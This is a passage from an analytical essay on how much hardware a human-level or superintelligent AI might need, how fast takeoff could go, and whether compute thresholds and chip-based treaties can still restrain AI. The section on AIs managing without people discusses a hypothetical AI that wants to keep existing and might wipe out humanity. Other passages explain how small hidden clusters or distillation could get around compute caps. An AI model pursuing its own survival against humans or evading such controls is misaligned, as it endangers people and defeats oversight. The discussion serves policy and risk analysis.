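Another commenter argued that because evolution keeps a change only if it helps immediately, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separately useful parts, perhaps 20 of them. Researchers who had found a few might already have a weak or very expensive human-level AI, and would still need years to find the others. A third commenter replied that people may copy the parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may not get it to run until the last piece is in place.

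Byrnes answers that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models cannot already do. His claim covers only the research that remains once a system can do more than language models, and he accepts that reaching that point may take decades. He also doubts that imitation would help, because a program that learns to repeat puzzling remarks, rather than asking what they mean as a person would, gains nothing that language models don't already have. In 2026 he added that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on huge amounts of data and computation, a dependence the new kind of AI would not share.

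In 2023 he had answered the point about large clusters, arguing that a university group or a new company might well make the discovery, because researchers run far more experiments on small computers than on the largest ones. The group or company might then use the machines it already had rather than spend time adapting the program to a giant data centre.

This is possible, but only if nearly everyone with a large cluster overlooks the method until it is almost finished. AI companies have strong reasons to test anything promising at large scale, and the switch to transformers helped most at that scale, so a large and wasteful first version seems more likely. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but that is no reason to think people will find one before they find a wasteful one.

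### Three possible sequences

Hardware needs and AI ability could develop together in at least three ways.

| Sequence | What it requires | How fast it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Small from the start | An unknown learning algorithm that works on a few chips, and whose early versions look useless | Two years or less from obscurity to superintelligence, by Byrnes's estimate |
| Large at first, small later | Human-level AI in a data centre, then a great reduction in the chips needed per copy | Possibly months to superintelligence in the data centre, but months to many years to reach one chip |
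| Large throughout, with more and more chips | AI that designs better chips, and later robots that build and run chip factories | At first perhaps no faster than in 2020–2024, later doubling in months or less |

The sequence in which the number of chips keeps growing follows Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which describes three ways for AI to speed up its own progress. An AI can write better AI software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. It can design better chips, which takes many months because factories have to adopt the new technology and then produce enough chips. With robots, it can also build more chip factories, which takes years.

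Feedback loops that include chip design and factories are slower than software alone, but more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought puts the chance at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design, and 90% with factories as well. This is partly because each doubling of total research on chips has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, and because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories. Forethought calls these percentages very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

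The chip loops also add room for growth. Forethought expects a 10¹²-fold gain from software, and estimates that better chips could multiply that by 10⁶ and more chips by another 10⁵, using energy available on Earth. In its gradual scenario, delays in making chips keep AI progress at a familiar pace at first, and it becomes extremely fast only later. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then finds ways to shorten those delays.

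Effective computing power now doubles about every three months. Forethought thinks it could conceivably double in a day, partly because fruit flies can double in number within days. Fruit fly brains show that small biological computers can multiply that fast, but factories that make general-purpose chips may never do so.

### From 10,000 chips to one

Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 chips for each copy, and that better software reduces this number by the same factor every year. The time until one chip is enough is:

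years = log(10,000) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

A threefold yearly reduction matches Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of how much algorithmic progress saves in running open models. Tenfold is the top of their range for how fast prices fall, and 60-fold is the highest estimate of how fast developers catch up in training efficiency.

AIs that do software research could shorten these times. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate was that they would make software progress eight times as fast. But a company with a million chips could run only 100 copies of this AI at first, which is probably too few for that speedup. Once each copy needed a hundredth as many chips, the company could run 10,000. The last column of the table assumes that software progresses at normal speed until then and at eight times normal speed afterwards.

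| Yearly reduction | Normal research speed | Eight times faster from the start | Eight times faster after the first hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 13 months | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 6 months | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 2.3 years | 3 months | 1.3 years |

These times assume that improvements don't get harder or easier to find as research continues, but Davidson and Houlden's formula allows for both. With a threefold yearly reduction and research eight times faster from the start, it gives about 18 months if r is 0.8 and about 10 months if r is 1.2, instead of 13. Over this distance, the initial increase in speed matters more than whether r is above or below 1.

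One data-centre chip still has roughly ten times the memory and bandwidth of a gaming card. Closing that gap at normal research speed would add about two years at the threefold rate and seven months at the 60-fold rate. Better chips would shorten the wait for anyone who buys them. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that better hardware and software together cut the cost of a fixed AI task fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall 10,000-fold in 6.6 years.

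The least certain assumption is that memory needs would shrink as fast as costs. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic rather than memory, and Bojie Li found no sign in tests that newer models store more facts in the same space. If the first human-level AI needs 10,000 chips mainly to store its knowledge, it may continue to need many chips for much longer than the table suggests.

### Fast without cheap hardware, or cheap without speed

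A takeoff could be over before the AI fits on one chip. In the example, a company with a million chips can run 10,000 copies once each copy needs only 100 chips, and all the copies would still be in data centres. The software intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson describe would also take place on chips that developers already have. A company could also grow quickly by buying or renting more chips, without making its AI more efficient.

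Cheap hardware does not guarantee a fast takeoff either. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further step in ability takes exponentially more computing power. People could then build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish only slightly more than one, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that leading defenders of an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. His criticism applies whether the AI runs on a gaming PC or in a data centre.

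A large supply of efficient minds is not enough to cause a fast takeoff. The world already has eight billion human brains, each running on about 20 watts, and science has still taken centuries to reach its current state. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because nobody can copy a trained scientist or edit her brain.

### Could AIs manage without people?

The number of chips each AI needs also affects whether AIs could survive without people. Some people think an AI that wants to keep existing would not wipe out humanity, because nobody would be left to run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks AIs could rebuild an industrial economy from what people left behind, after very little preparation. He finds this more plausible if existing chips can run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

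In 2023 he imagined a world with no people, one AI server, a solar panel and a single remote-controlled robot. The robot builds a second, crude robot from scrapped car parts, the two build two more, and so on. He admitted that this would not work if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end graphics cards.

A robot could plausibly salvage and connect the solar panels and battery needed to run one RTX 5090, for example, but hardly the equipment needed to run 10,000. A 400-watt panel produces about 80 watts averaged over day and night in a reasonably sunny place, so one card would need about seven panels and 10,000 cards would need about 72,000.

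At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. If a mind takes 10,000 H100s, those chips could run only about 1,570 minds, which would struggle to operate mines, power grids and factories across the world. The same chips could do enough arithmetic for about 157 million minds if each takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Byrnes's cautious upper estimate. That is roughly the number he envisions, though memory limits might reduce how many could run.

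Even a large population of AIs would have to start making new chips before the old ones wore out. To do that without people, they would need machines able to do all the physical work in the supply chain, from mining to building factories. Forethought expects chip production to be the last part of AI development to be automated, partly because robotics has progressed slowly. Until then, an AI that cared about its long-term survival would have a reason to keep people alive and working, even if it needed very few chips to run.

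## Can limits on chips still work if little hardware is needed?

Most plans to restrain advanced AI by law rely on controlling chips, because chips are much easier to find and count than software. Anyone can copy a program at almost no cost and send it abroad in minutes, but a leading AI system takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

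Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips stands out by its size and power use, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

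Limits on chips work best if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable as von Neumann, inspectors would have to search ordinary homes. He thought governing such AI would require something like totalitarian surveillance. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor household computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

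### What a training threshold is worth after five years

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so lawmakers use the amount of training computation as a rough substitute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure from January 2027. A 2023 US presidential order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. None of these rules limits the size of training runs.

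A fixed threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. If efficiency rises g-fold a year, then after t years a training run at the threshold produces a model that would have taken gᵗ times as much computation at the start. With the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, the European threshold after five years is worth:

10²⁵ × 3⁵ = 10²⁵ × 243 = about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After five years, a developer could stay under the threshold and still train a model equivalent to one with 120 times GPT-4's computation. The result depends heavily on the yearly gain:

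| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁵ FLOP is worth after five years | Threshold that would be as strict as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But 16 H100s could perform 4.1 × 10²² FLOP in about a month, so a threshold that low would cover university departments and small companies. The table may also overstate the problem for small training runs, since Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved much less at small scale.

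Regulators could lower a threshold every year to keep up with steady progress, but they might get little warning of a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A threshold based on training also doesn't account for how long a model reasons once it is running.

### Who reaches a dangerous ability first?

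Better efficiency helps the largest developers as well as the smallest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines cheaper chips and better algorithms into one measure, the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over time, more people can afford any given ability (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders usually reach each new ability first, and others follow.

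Suppose one developer can afford 1,000 times as much training computation as another. If efficiency triples every year, the smaller developer will match the larger one's present model after:

log(1,000) ÷ log(3) = about 6.3 years

By then the larger developer will have a much better model. Pilz and colleagues hope that governments and companies can prepare in the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless people. The leading developers could use their models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

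This period is much shorter if a leading developer publishes its model's parameters, because nobody else has to pay to train it. Models that fit on one gaming card have recently been about 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, rather than six years. Smaller developers also catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now gives almost no advantage at that task. Pilz and colleagues think large developers might still be able to defend against others' models by running many more copies of their own.

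Some attacks are hard to stop even with a better model. For example, a very capable protein-design program might not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker program. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways of restricting such abilities before they spread.

Byrnes was more pessimistic, because he thought that when the danger is something like a man-made pandemic, what an AI can do matters more than whether other AIs are ahead of it. More capable AIs would help only if their owners used them to protect everyone, and he doubted that they would. He compared the problem to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world's many clever people and powerful institutions have not banned it. Most are not trying to, a few have tried and failed, and some support the research.

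This is a good reason to doubt that a lead will automatically produce a defence, but weaker evidence that defence is impossible. For a biological attack, an AI on a gaming PC would still need materials and laboratory work from suppliers, which governments can regulate whatever computer the AI runs on. Attacks carried out entirely through software don't need such suppliers.

### Two proposals for hard limits

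Some researchers want governments to forbid the largest training runs, not just require reports on them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues have since drafted a much stricter agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the limits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed looser limits, which would cap both the computation that goes into an AI and the speed at which it runs.

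| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10²³ FLOP | no separate limit; it counts towards the total |
| Reporting of training runs from | 10²² FLOP, with approval needed | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Limit on running speed | none | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |
| Extra monitoring of clusters above | 16 H100s or the equivalent | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s |
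| Research on better algorithms | restricted | no general restriction |

Scher and colleagues chose their limits on training runs and clusters to work together. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily complete a forbidden training run. Their cluster limit also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes. Forty RTX 5090s have exactly that much, enough to run two copies of Mistral's Large 4 at 4 bits per parameter.

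At the threefold yearly rate, in about four years a single RTX 5090 could do what takes 16 H100s now. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, training on scattered machines, and faster or more efficient AI chips, but still allows work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments would interview these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers.

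Their main precedent for secrecy is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The comparison is imperfect because someone who learns how to make a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, while someone who discovers a very efficient training method might already own enough hardware to use it.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues assumes that nobody can build a dangerous AI with less than 10²⁴ FLOP using the methods of 2025. They accept that it would not hold if someone built a very different kind of AI that needs far less computation. Byrnes expects this to happen. He estimates that twenty years of human learning takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, well below the level the draft bans, and 16 H100s could do that much computation in about six weeks. The developers would legally need approval, but inspectors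 would be unlikely to notice if they didn't seek it.

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could need regular permission to keep working and block connections to chips not on an approved list. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message, because no signal travels faster than light. A distilled model's total computation would include the computation used to train its teacher, so a developer could not get around the cap by distilling a forbidden large model.

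Aguirre's caps are based on the assumption that a runaway to superintelligence needs an enormous amount of hardware. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is 100,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, so one permitted system might do as much arithmetic as 100,000 human brains. Aguirre admits that a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent human-level AI unless it is quite low. To prevent that, he relies on safety regulation and on strict legal liability for AIs that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He also admits that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and that better algorithms might require lower caps or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. Since he would let most algorithm research continue, his caps would weaken in the same way as the European threshold.

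### How much time could limits buy?

Limits on chips could delay the discovery of a small superintelligent program even if they could not stop anyone from running it. Finding the program may take far more computation than running it, because researchers would need to run many experiments first, so an agreement that took away large clusters would slow the search.

We can roughly estimate the delay from the guess in the AI 2027 interviews that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work 40% more slowly. If algorithms also improved 40% more slowly, measured on a logarithmic scale, their efficiency would rise 27-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. A threshold would then take more than eight years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in five. The draft agreement might cause a longer delay, because it would also restrict the research itself.

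However, researchers with only small machines would have more reason to look for methods that run on them. If the missing discovery is an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, they might make it with a few chips, and limits on large clusters would not delay it much.

The delay also depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to reach the present frontier. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose.

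Limits on training are most useful before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments must also control who runs it and for what purpose, which is much harder to check than training. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence closer just by running. That judgement is less secure now that AI companies use their models for a growing share of their own research.

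Governments also cannot recall models that developers have already released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using the released models, so their draft limits only further training of them, to 10²³ FLOP. But at the speed they assume, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about ten weeks, so a small hidden cluster could break this rule far more easily than the ban on large new training runs.

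Published ideas are as hard to withdraw as published parameters. The research papers on transformers, distillation and training over the internet are public, and thousands of engineers know how to use the methods. A research ban could slow the next discovery, but people would still know these methods. Somebody could also keep a model the size of Large 4 on a one-terabyte disk until an agreement collapsed.
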